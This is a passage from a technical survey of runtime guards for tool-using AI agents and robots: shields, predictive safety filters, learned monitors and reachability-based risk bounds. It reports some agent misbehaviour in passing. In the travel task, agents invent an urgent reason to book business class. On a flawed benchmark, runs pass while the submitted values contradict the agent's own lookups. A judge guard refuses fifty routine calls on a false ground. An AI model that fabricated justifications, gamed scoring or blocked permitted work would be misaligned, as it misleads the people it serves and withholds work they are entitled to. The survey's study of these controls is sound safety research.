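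Part of the gain came from consistency. On MANTRA's airline tasks, Haiku succeeded in 67% of single runs both with and without the shield, but the shield raised the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded from 55% to 64%. On the retail tasks, the shield raised Haiku's single-run rate from 29% to 41% but had little effect on the five-run measure.

The size of some gains is uncertain. Unshielded Qwen3 passed 45% of the operations tasks in the main results but 28% in a later table covering the same 47 tasks. With the prompt shield and the same labeler, it passed 64%, so the improvement is either 19 or 36 percentage points.

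The token shield helped mainly where the agent ignored advice. It raised Llama 3.1's scores from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% across the MANTRA domains. On AgentOrca, the prompt shield did better for all four open models, including Llama. Anand and colleagues describe the delay per call as negligible, but the token shield also led agents to make more calls. On the airline tasks, Qwen3 proposed an average of 14.2 calls per task instead of 3.1. Multiplying by the average time per call gives roughly 205 seconds per task instead of 58, compared with about 70 for the prompt shield.

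A third benchmark, confusingly named SOP-Bench, was unreliable. Its patient-registration tool ignores the agent's inputs and returns the correct answer anyway, and its scorer doesn't check the inputs either. In 68% of unshielded Qwen3's registration runs that were scored as successful, the agent had submitted values that contradicted its own lookups. The prompt shield blocked such calls, but blocking them earned no credit on the benchmark, so Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

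### AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard as baselines

On MANTRA, the researchers also compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard, the language-model judge from the Agent-C tests. They wrote the AgentSpec rules with MENTOR's own translation loop, and these rules performed comparably to rules from AgentSpec's generator. A language model could rewrite Progent's rules during a run. The share of single runs that succeeded on the operations tasks was:

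| Guard | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 62% | 72% | 63% |
| AgentSpec | 34% | 71% | 84% | 69% |
| Progent | 27% | 66% | 75% | 65% |
| DynaGuard | 20% | 34% | 51% | 39% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 61% | 80% | 79% | 84% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 58% | 70% | 74% | 73% |

On the stricter five-run measure, Gemma 4 reached 72% with MENTOR's prompt shield, 62% with AgentSpec, 47% with Progent and 28% with DynaGuard. With Qwen3.6, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR, though the difference is within the margin of error.

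The travel task shows why the other guards often failed. When an agent without a shield asked for business class, the booking tool rejected the request with a message that business class required an urgent reason, and the agent often then invented one. AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and in five runs the agent booked nothing. Progent's rules checked only that the class was one of the three that exist, so they allowed both the request and the invented reason. DynaGuard blocked the initial request in 12 runs and allowed it in two.

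In one airline task, DynaGuard also refused 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups. Its stated reason, that each call required the user's confirmation, was wrong.

The comparison partly reflects how the researchers used AgentSpec, since a developer could have used its `invoke_action` enforcement to book economy. MENTOR's advantage is that its solver finds such a repair automatically. The tests didn't include Agent-C, the closest earlier system, because its code was not available.

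### What the proof leaves out

The game represents the formulas exactly, and the template's guarantee covers every tool result that the game allows. But the guarantee holds only relative to the formulas, and language models produce both the formulas and many of the facts that MENTOR feeds into them.

Translation quality mattered a great deal on some tasks. Anand and colleagues repeated the operations tests with rules from different models, this time requiring three successful runs. Qwen3 passed 64% of the tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 68% with rules from GPT-5.5, but only 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet. On the retail tasks, Sonnet's rules did at least as well as those from Opus. The researchers acknowledge that even a strong model may misread an ambiguous rule.

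A poor labeler can make a shield worse than no shield. In the MANTRA domain with the magnesium patient, Qwen3 passed 80% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, again over three runs. With ordinary open models as labelers, it passed between 2% and 7%. Without any shield, it passed at least 33%, even when a task counted only if all five runs succeeded. With a small open model that the researchers trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it passed 68%, so the labeler doesn't have to be large.

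These errors can affect the scores, unlike in the Agent-C tests, because MANTRA's checks are separate from MENTOR's rules. But the same four researchers built MANTRA, and language models wrote both its checks and MENTOR's rules. If the models misread a sentence the same way both times, the benchmark would count the mistake as compliance. The AgentOrca results are better evidence in this respect, since another team built that benchmark.

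Like Agent-C, MENTOR covers only tool calls, so it would not intervene if an agent booked the right flight and then gave the traveller the wrong departure time.

### A shield for a four-legged robot

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command such as "gallop forward quickly" into a 17-bit binary number. Four bits give the speed, two give the gait, and the rest describe the feet, turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and external disturbances.

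The rules can compare these numbers directly. One requires that

G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3).

Since every number has a fixed width, the robot and its environment have finitely many possible moves at each step. A program can therefore always decide whether a shield exists and build one if it does, although the worst-case computing time grows very quickly. Ray's proof that no program can check every rule depended on counters without an upper limit, which this robot doesn't have.

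A language model writes MENTOR's rules, while the robot's rules are formal from the start and are never given to its language models. If one of those models mistranslates a command, the robot may do something the user didn't want, but its shield still applies the rules to the resulting action. The robot's shield also corrects the action itself, for example by changing a gallop to a trot at moderate speed, whereas MENTOR only suggests a replacement and waits for the agent to propose it.

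Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulated scenarios of 1,000 steps each. Without the shield, a human operator's commands led to 495 safety violations, and a language-model planner's commands led to 560. With the shield, there were none. Explaining each correction to the planner reduced its repeated unsafe proposals by an average of 59%. In a separate test with odd or vague commands, the shield lowered the robot's average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08.

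The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step. The paper reports that translating a command took less than 4 milliseconds, which seems too fast for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the claim that the whole system fits within the robot's 20-millisecond control cycle needs confirmation. The system has yet to be tested on a physical robot, where the sensors will have to detect a slippery floor before the rule about slippery floors can apply.

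Fixed-width numbers could also represent the office assistant's spending cap, but the designer would have to choose the width carefully because fixed-width arithmetic wraps around when a result is too large. Ten bits can hold totals from $0 to $1,023. With a $1,000 cap, a proposed $500 transfer after a $600 payment would give a total of $1,100 − $1,024 = $76, and the shield would allow it. The rule therefore needs either a wider number or an explicit check for overflow.

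## Predictive safety filters and the check that a way back exists

Computing a shield requires considering every state the system could be in, so the method works only if there are few enough states. A *predictive safety filter* plans only from the current state. When the agent proposes an action, the filter searches for a plan that starts with that action and ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds none, it looks for the action closest to the proposed one that has such a plan. The filter has to predict what each action will do, and for tool calls the prediction may have to come from a test run, a simulator or a model learned from past runs.

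### The filter as an optimization problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger designed the filter for learned controllers of physical systems. They described it in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) and in the journal version, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2021).

Let x be the current state and u the proposed command. Let f be the model, so that f(x, v) is the state that follows x after command v. The filter looks for a plan of N commands, v₀ to v_{N−1}, that makes

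‖v₀ − u‖

as small as possible, subject to four conditions:

- The plan starts from the current state, so x₀ = x.
- Each state follows from the previous one, so xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, vᵢ).
- Every state and command in the plan stays within the system's limits.
- The plan ends in a *terminal safe set* S, so x_N ∈ S.

S must contain only states from which some known controller can keep the system within its limits forever. For a rover that has to avoid a wall, S could contain the states in which it stands still.

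The filter executes v₀ and repeats the search at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed command, the smallest distance is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the command as little as possible. A Simplex system would make the rover brake fully, while this filter might only slow it down. Black-Box Simplex also uses stored backup plans, but its baseline controller supplies them and its decision module never adjusts a command.

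### Why the previous plan still works

Suppose the filter found a plan at the previous step and executed its first command. If the model is correct, the system is now in the predicted state x₁. The remaining commands, v₁ to v_{N−1}, still lead through permitted states into S, so they form a safe plan with N − 1 steps. A solution at one step therefore guarantees a solution at the next, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

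If the controller for S also keeps the system inside S, the filter can add one of that controller's commands to the end and has a full plan of N steps again. Wabersich and Zeilinger don't require the controller to do this. When their filter finds no full-length plan, it searches for one with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. After N such steps, the system has reached S and the known controller takes over. So if the filter has a safe plan at the start, the system stays safe forever, even though the filter never plans more than N steps ahead.

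### Starting a server under a spending cap

Suppose an agent can rent a server for $20 a step. Shutting the server down takes two further steps, which the provider also bills, and the agent may spend at most $100. The terminal safe set contains every state in which the server is off and spending is within the cap, because doing nothing then costs nothing. The cheapest plan that starts the server and reaches this set has three billed steps, so the filter allows the start only if

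spent + 20 + 2 × 20 ≤ 100.

| Spent so far | Total after the start | Total after shutdown | One-step check | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $50 | $90 | Allows | Allows |
| $50 | $70 | $110 | Allows | Refuses |

With $50 spent, a one-step check lets the agent start the server because that brings the total to only $70. The agent then can't stay within budget, since shutting the server down brings the total to $110 and leaving it on costs even more.

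The agent that had spent $30 starts the server, which brings its spending to $50, and then proposes to keep the server running for another step. That step and the shutdown would bring the total to $50 + $20 + $40 = $110, so the filter refuses. It doesn't need to find a new plan, because the previous one still contains the two shutdown steps, which end at $90.

Looking further ahead helps only if the plan must also end safely. When the agent has spent $50, a two-step check predicts totals of $70 and $90 and allows the start. If the plan must end with the server off, two steps are too few, and the filter blocks every start, even when the agent has spent nothing. A horizon that is too short makes a predictive filter too strict, whereas it made the probabilistic shield for the payment hold too lenient.

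The plan also has to include everything that is already running. If one server is on and the agent has spent $30, starting a second brings the total to $30 + 3 × $40 = $150. A check that counts only the new server would give $90.

The objective carries over to tool calls less well than the conditions do, because tool calls lack the natural measure of distance that steering angles have. With $50 already spent, a server that costs $15 a step would bring the total to $95, and a filter that measures distance in dollars might substitute it for the one the agent requested. But the smaller server may be too slow for the job. A designer would do better to refuse the call and suggest the cheaper server, as MENTOR does with its repaired calls.

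### When the model is wrong

The argument for recursive feasibility depends on the system reaching the predicted state. If it doesn't, the rest of the old plan was computed for a different state and may no longer be safe. Suppose the provider charges $24 a step instead of $20. An agent that has spent $30 starts the server, and the total after shutdown is $102. The filter detects the error only when the first bill arrives, and by then no plan stays within the cap.

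Wabersich and Zeilinger deal with this by making the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. If a limit is 1, the state i steps ahead has to stay below 1 − εᵢ, where

ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε(√ρ)ⁱ.

The basic margin is ε. Therate ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller can bring the system back to its planned path, and smaller values mean faster correction. After one step, a state that was i + 1 steps ahead is only i steps ahead, so it needs less margin. The margin shrinks by ε(√ρ)ⁱ, which leaves room for what remains of the latest prediction error after i steps of correction, so the old plan, suitably corrected, still works.

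For every choice of ε, there is a level of model error below which the filter provably keeps the system safe at all times with a chosen probability. This guarantee requires a safe plan at the start and an error bound that holds at all times with that same probability. The filter also avoids plans that pass through states where the model has too little data to be reliable.

In a simulated test, a learning controller had to swing a pendulum upright without passing 185 degrees, so it could overshoot by at most 5 degrees. The model started with a little data collected near the hanging position. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds, the controller succeeded without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the controller broke the limits. The plans had 20 steps, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which makes the margin about 38% by the end of a plan.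 Wabersich and Zeilinger chose these values by running simulations, so the test doesn't establish that the theorem's conditions held.

Spending is harder to protect in this way because a later call can't correct an overcharge. This corresponds to ρ = 1, which the theorem excludes, and the margins add up in full. If the price could rise to $25 a step, the filter must reserve $75 for the three steps and allow a start only when the agent has spent at most $25. If the shutdown might fail indefinitely, no margin is large enough, and the agent needs another way to stop the billing, such as a limit that the provider enforces.

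In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that even small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with softer limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original problem has one. A gate can't recover money already spent, but it can follow a similar approach once no safe plan exists. Refusing every call would leave the server running at $20 a step, so the gate should shut it down and keep the excess as small as possible.

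### A monitor and a fallback learned from consequences

For many agents, nobody can write down f. Pandya and colleagues therefore train a language model, which they call ReGuard, to estimate whether a way back exists and to propose the actions needed to take it.

The designer first defines a *margin* ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure. For the server, it is $100 minus the amount spent. The value of a situation z is the worst margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure:

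V(z) = max over policies of the minimum of ℓ(s_t) over all t ≥ 0.

If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable. For a proposed action a that leads to state s′ and situation z′, the monitor uses

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]},

where E is the average over possible outcomes. ReGuard lets the action run if Q is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. Starting the server has a Q of −10 when the agent has spent $50 and +10 when it has spent $30, so a perfectly learned monitor would agree with the predictive filter in both cases.

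Because the monitor uses the average, it is less strict than a shield that assumes the worst outcome. If an action leads to a value of +10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, the average is +4, and the action can pass. This doesn't matter in the driving test, where each action has only one outcome, but it could matter for a tool that occasionally fails badly.

ReGuard learns Q by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulator, observes the margins that follow and repeatedly adjusts its estimate towards

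(1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}.

With γ slightly below 1, this repeated adjustment converges to a single solution. Pandya and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, treating its scores for possible next tokens as the Q-values. Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping, each on one graphics card.

The factor γ makes the estimate slightly too high, even after perfect training. Suppose the agent has spent $40.50, so starting the server leads to $100.50. The true value is −0.50, but the formula above gives about +0.10, so the monitor would allow the start. This happens because the formula also counts the larger margins along the way. A designer could correct for this by requiring Q to exceed some positive number.

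### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, the agent reads a description of a car's position and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. The car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. ReGuard was first tested as the driver, against several other models:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy that filter's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
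| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter that had access to the true state, although its only input was text. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative because those models had no training on the task, while ReGuard was trained on a course whose obstacles never moved. The results don't show how well it would perform on a new course.

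ReGuard's monitor rejected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed. It allowed the rest because it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover. A predictive filter avoids this error, as long as its model is right, because it allows an action only if it has found a plan for recovering afterward.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other driving models, and each had a higher success rate with it than with any other guardrail tested. One of the other guardrails was LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, which they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The retrained model had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could stop the simulation, which isn't an option for a car on a real road. Giving it a competent fallback didn't help much, because it raised the alarm when recovery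 was no longer possible. The monitor and the fallback have to match, just as a Simplex switching condition has to fit its baseline controller.

The shopping test is closer to ordinary tool calls. The agent has to bring a cart under $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. In one case, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded Llama-3.1-8B agent removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, leaving items at $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99. With two removals left, the lowest total it could reach was $50.99. The third removal had made failure certain, but a check on the total alone would have missed this because each removal lowered the total. The agent finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

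ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. Without special training, GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and the Llama models with four or five. Eight carts are too few to separate these systems reliably. The task also doesn't need a learned guardrail, because a program can determine exactly whether a way back exists by adding up the prices of the items that would remain after the agent removed the most expensive ones.

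In the third test, the guardrail advised another language model that played a driver. When the guardrail stepped in only at risky moments, the share of successful drives rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's own monitor decided when to step in, but the researchers supplied the correct steering action. The test therefore measured how well ReGuard recognised danger and persuaded the driver, but not whether it could work out the safe action itself.

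Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that learned values come with no proof that they are correct, and suggest that statistical tests after training could provide some guarantees. Their method also requires a simulator that reliably reports whether a run ended in harm, and few office tasks have one. If the policy changes, the guardrail has to be retrained.

### ProbGuard and the odds of staying safe

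*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures from recorded runs instead. The system was earlier called Pro2Guard and comes from the group that built AgentSpec. It describes each state by a few true-or-false conditions and counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. The counts give a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

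In one of their examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Out of 184 recorded moves from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", 31 led to "stove on", so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17%. To avoid treating a move as impossible just because it never occurred in the recordings, ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every move that makes physical sense. A program then computes P_safe, the probability that a run from the current state never becomes unsafe. ProbGuard intervenes if

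P_safe < θ

for a threshold θ that the operator chooses. It either halts the agent or adds a warning to the prompt, which the agent may ignore.

This prediction differs from a search for a way back, as the server example shows. Suppose the agent has been in the state "server running, $50 spent" 100 times and shut the server down immediately in 80 of them. Ignoring the added counts, P_safe is 0.8. ProbGuard's estimate depends on the current state and not on the proposed call. With θ = 0.9, it therefore intervenes even if the agent is about to shut the server down, and with θ = 0.7, it does nothing even if the agent is about to keep the server running. A predictive filter would allow the shutdown and refuse the call that keeps the server running.

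The researchers tested ProbGuard on a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings kept about 80% of the completed tasks and still removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs. Halting can also leave a hazard in place, such as a stove that stays on because the robot was on the porch when it halted.

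ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, the driving software from the AgentSpec tests, which doesn't use a language model. It predicted every violation in seven scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of these it came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the check takes. The earliest warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, required θ = 0.7, at which the false alarm rate was 100%.

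### What ProbGuard's statistical bound covers

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a bound of the form "probably approximately correct". If ProbGuard has seen enough runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimated P_safe − true P_safe| ≤ ε.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving models need 185 to 1,016, under a weaker version of the guarantee that treats moves missing from the recordings as impossible. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the bound doesn't apply to any of the results above. Even if it did, the true probability behind an estimate of 0.95 could be 0.85, below a 0.9 threshold.

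The bound also holds only if the chosen facts capture everything that affects the risk. For the stove, the facts are whether it is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. A robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are therefore in the same state and get the same predicted risk. More recordings would make the estimate of that shared risk more precise but wouldn't separate the two cases. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover an inadequate choice of facts. An engineer could add a fact such as "away for more than five minutes", but would then have to collect enough runs for the additional states.

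### Dry runs, simulators and learned predictions

A *dry run* executes the proposed call on a copy of the system. Tether does this when it runs a command on a disposable layer of the file system. A call's effects can be very different from what its text suggests. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records what each call changes in a sandbox. In one example, two tools both look reasonable, but one moves files and updates a log, while the other deletes a shared cache. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which replays stored calls against sample data, describes a call that looks harmful but does nothing, because it filters job candidates by a field that doesn't exist.

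A dry run can also test whether a way back exists, if the gate runs the calls that would undo the change. It can't predict how a bank or the recipient of an email will respond. The original system may also change before the real call runs, and substitutes for outside tools may behave differently from the real ones. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent practises on invented banking data before it writes the program for the real account, and its instructions include a warning that the practice tools behave differently from the real ones.

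A simulator can run long plans thousands of times, including ones that end in disaster, as ReGuard's training requires. But someone has to build the simulator, and a plan that is safe there may fail in the real system for the same reason as in the $24 server example.

Language models can predict the effects of unfamiliar tools without a simulator. Systems such as WebDreamer use them to predict one or more steps ahead on websites and filter the agent's actions, and *SafePred* (2026) applies the same approach to safety. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that predicting ahead for every action can take a lot of compute. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that such predictions can be unreliable, and that even reliable ones may fail to change what the agent does. A gate that acts on the prediction itself doesn't depend on the agent's response, but it still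 needs the prediction to be reliable.

| Source of prediction | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Totals, dates and known prices | Covers only effects that someone has written down |
| Dry run | Changes to files and databases | Can't copy the outside world |
| Simulator | Long plans and training | May differ from the real system |
| Counts from past runs | Estimating how often an agent gets into trouble | Describes past behaviour, not the proposed call |
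| Language model | Unfamiliar tools | Unreliable and often slow |

A designer can combine these sources by letting the less reliable ones add refusals but never overrule a refusal based on a calculation. The calls that form the way back must be exempt from the added refusals. If a learned monitor misclassified the server's shutdown as risky and blocked it, the agent would keep paying $20 a step, and the plan that justified starting the server would no longer be available.

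## Reachability analysis and a risk bound for any model behind the filter

A predictive safety filter searches forwards from the current state for one way back to a safe state, and repeats the search at every step. *Backward reachability* starts from the unsafe states and finds every state from which the controller can't avoid them. The filter then only has to keep the system out of that set. Engineers usually compute the set from equations of motion, which tool calls don't have. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses an agent's logs instead. It also gives an upper bound on the risk of irreversible harm that, under certain assumptions, holds for any language model behind the filter.

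### Working backwards from the unsafe states

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that have to stay five miles apart. States in which they are closer than that are unsafe. The analysis adds every state from which the second aircraft could bring them too close within a given time, however well the first one flies. The enlarged set is called the *backward reachable tube*. The analysis treats the second aircraft as an opponent, as in the games used to construct shields, because this covers everything it might do, though its pilot need not be hostile.

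The computation uses a margin ℓ(x), negative exactly when state x is unsafe, and the value V(x) that ReGuard learns to approximate, which is the worst margin the system will reach if the controller does its best. If f(x, u) is again the state that follows x after command u, and nothing disturbs the system, then

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

So the value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value available at the next step. The tube is the set of states where V is negative. In continuous time, the condition becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name.

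For the rover from the Simplex example, ℓ can be the distance d to the wall. The best the rover can do is brake, so at speed v and with maximum deceleration a,

V = d − v²/(2a).

In that example, the rover is 5 m from the wall and needs 4 m to stop, so its value is 1 m. Holding its speed until the next decision would lower the value to −1 m. The filter in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* runs a proposed command if the value at the next state is at least zero, and otherwise runs the command that leads to the highest value. Here it brakes, as the Simplex decision module did. If the floor might be slippery enough to halve the braking, stopping could take 8 m, so the value is already 5 − 8 = −3 m and the filter should have acted earlier.

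A Simplex designer has to supply a fallback controller and find the states from which it works. The value function provides both, and the set of states it gives is the largest possible, because no controller can guarantee safety from a state inside the tube.

### The cost of each added variable

V has a simple formula for the rover, but for most systems a program has to compute it at every point of a grid. With 100 grid points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* puts the practical limit at about six variables. Its example of a car on a race track has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million.

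Faster hardware helps with small problems. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that computes the tube 112 times a second for a three-variable pursuit problem and 61 times a second for a four-variable one. Earlier programs typically took minutes or hours, so engineers computed the tube in advance and the robot relied on it even if the wind or the obstacles had changed. The new solver can update the tube while the robot moves, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some systems can also be split into smaller parts that a program can solve separately, such as the ten-variable model of a four-rotor drone that Bansal and colleagues describe.

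None of this makes a grid practical for an agent whose situation includes an inbox, a file system and a long conversation. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the grid.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability inside the language model. Each new token is a time step, and the state is the model's internal representation of the latest token. A classifier for offensive language supplies the margin, and a small neural network learns the value. When the value falls too low, the method slightly changes the representation to steer the model towards other words. On Llama 2 7B, one version of the monitor recognised 98% of the offensive responses but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. Across five models, steering prevented 54% to 85% of offensive responses. The method steers text, and a gate for tool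 calls would need a different margin because a request to send $5,000 to a thief can contain no offensive language. The learned value is also as unproven as ReGuard's.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies reachability forwards to robots. GPT-4o proposes a few steps of movement, and a program computes a region that contains every position the robot could reach by following them. The program computes this region from 600 recorded steps of the robot's past movement, without equations for how the robot moves. If the region touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan. If that fails, the robot follows its last safe plan, which ends in a stop, much as in Black-Box Simplex. A simulated wheeled robot had no collisions, and each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds. A small real car also reached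 its target without hitting anything. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot detects them at once, and that the recordings are good enough to establish a limit on how abruptly the robot's behaviour can change.

Both methods keep continuous quantities. Baheri and Wei instead reduce the agent's situation to a short list of facts, which makes an exact calculation possible again.

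### A finite model of the agent's task

An engineer chooses the facts, which are true-or-false statements such as "the agent can write to files", "the agent is in a protected folder" or "an irreversible call has run". A *state* is one combination of these facts, so four facts give at most 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, and a type can include a class of arguments, such as "delete a file in a protected folder". One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

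The method relies on four assumptions about this model:

- The facts capture all the relevant history. Once the current state and the next call are known, the rest of the transcript doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next.
- Harm is permanent. A run that enters an unsafe state stays in one.
- HALT always works and is safe.
- The outcome of a call depends on the state and the call, not on which model made it.

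The third assumption excludes some tasks. If the agent has rented a server for $20 a step, handing control to a person doesn't stop the billing. HALT would also have to shut down the server.

Suppose for now that the probabilities are known, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that call a in state s leads to state s′. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest risk of harm that any controller could cause from s within k more calls. Unlike the rover's value, this is a probability, so lower is better. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is 0 in every state that isn't unsafe. Otherwise

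Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. This is *reach-avoid value iteration*. The maximum stands for a controller that picks the most dangerous permitted call every time.

### Confidence sets from ordinary logs

In practice, nobody knows P, so Baheri and Wei estimate it by counting. If a call led to harm in 40 of 4,000 logged uses from the same state, the estimate is 1%. The true figure could be higher, so they surround the estimate with a *confidence set* of all the probabilities consistent with the logs.

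For each pair of state and call, which they call a row, the engineer first lists every outcome that is possible. The set then contains every distribution over the listed outcomes whose distance from the estimate is at most

β = √((2/n₀) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here k is the number of listed outcomes, n₀ the number of logged uses, R the number of rows, and δ the permitted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. With two outcomes, 15 rows, δ = 5% and 4,000 uses,

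β = √((2/4000) · ln(2 × 15/0.05)) ≈ 0.057.

Moving a probability p from one outcome to another changes the total by 2p, so at most half of β, about 2.8 percentage points, can move from the safe outcome to the harmful one. Adding this to the logged risk of 1% gives a worst-case risk of 3.8%.

The engineer has to fix n₀ before looking at the logs, and the program uses exactly the first n₀ outcomes. This wastes any later outcomes, but the usual formulas apply only to a fixed sample size, and the total number of logged uses can depend on the outcomes being averaged. For example, an agent may stop using a tool after its first failure.

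The final calculation takes the worst case over both calls and probabilities:

V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted a, and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

C(s, a) is the confidence set for call a in state s. For each call, the program finds the worst q directly by moving as much probability as β allows from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous ones. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no controller that uses only permitted calls has a higher risk than V̄.

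Suppose the office assistant repeatedly deletes temporary files, and each deletion has a logged 1% chance of destroying something important. With the same β, the bound grows as follows:

| Deletions | Risk if 1% is exact | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 32.3% |

The bound covers the whole task, whereas the probabilistic shield for the payment hold limited only the risk of each decision, and those risks added up over the task. But uncertainty also adds up in this bound, so a long task needs many more logs. With 16,000 uses, β halves, but the bound for ten deletions falls only to about 22%.

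A call that never appears in the logs has no estimate, so its confidence set contains every distribution over its listed outcomes, including the one that makes the worst outcome certain. If harm is on the list, the calculation assumes the call will cause it, and the filter has to block the call or keep the agent from reaching the state where the call is available. The same applies to any row with fewer than n₀ uses, such as one with 3,999 when n₀ is 4,000. The logs therefore need enough normal work to cover the calls the agent needs, but they don't need to contain any accidents.

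### Replacing the language model

The calculation doesn't use the language model. The first maximum covers a controller that reads the whole transcript, chooses at random or acts adversarially, and the probabilities describe only what the tools do. A company can therefore replace the model without recomputing the bound. Shields already have this property, so Baheri and Wei don't claim it as new. They contribute a way to get the guarantee from logs that an agent happened to produce, without a simulator or starting assumptions about how likely each outcome is.

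The bound no longer holds if the tools, the permissions, the facts or the definition of harm change. A new model can also invalidate it if the action types are too broad. Suppose the logs record only `delete`, without the path, and the old model deleted only its own temporary files. A new model that deletes customers' files makes the same type of call with much worse results, so the old estimate is wrong for it. To prevent this, the action type or the facts must include every argument that affects the outcome.

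The environment must also respond to an action in the same way whichever model takes it. A file system does this when a file is deleted, but a person answering emails may respond differently to a more persuasive writer. The method therefore suits file operations better than email.

### Choosing which calls to forbid

A filter that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, so some filter always meets the operator's risk limit. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting everything, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound is low enough. It prioritizes removals that reduce the risk most with the least disruption, which depends on how often a competent agent would use the call. It also tries to keep the goal reachable. The result isn't necessarily the least restrictive filter that meets the limit.

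The program can choose the filter from the same logs used to certify it. If all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for every possible filter at once, including one chosen from those logs.

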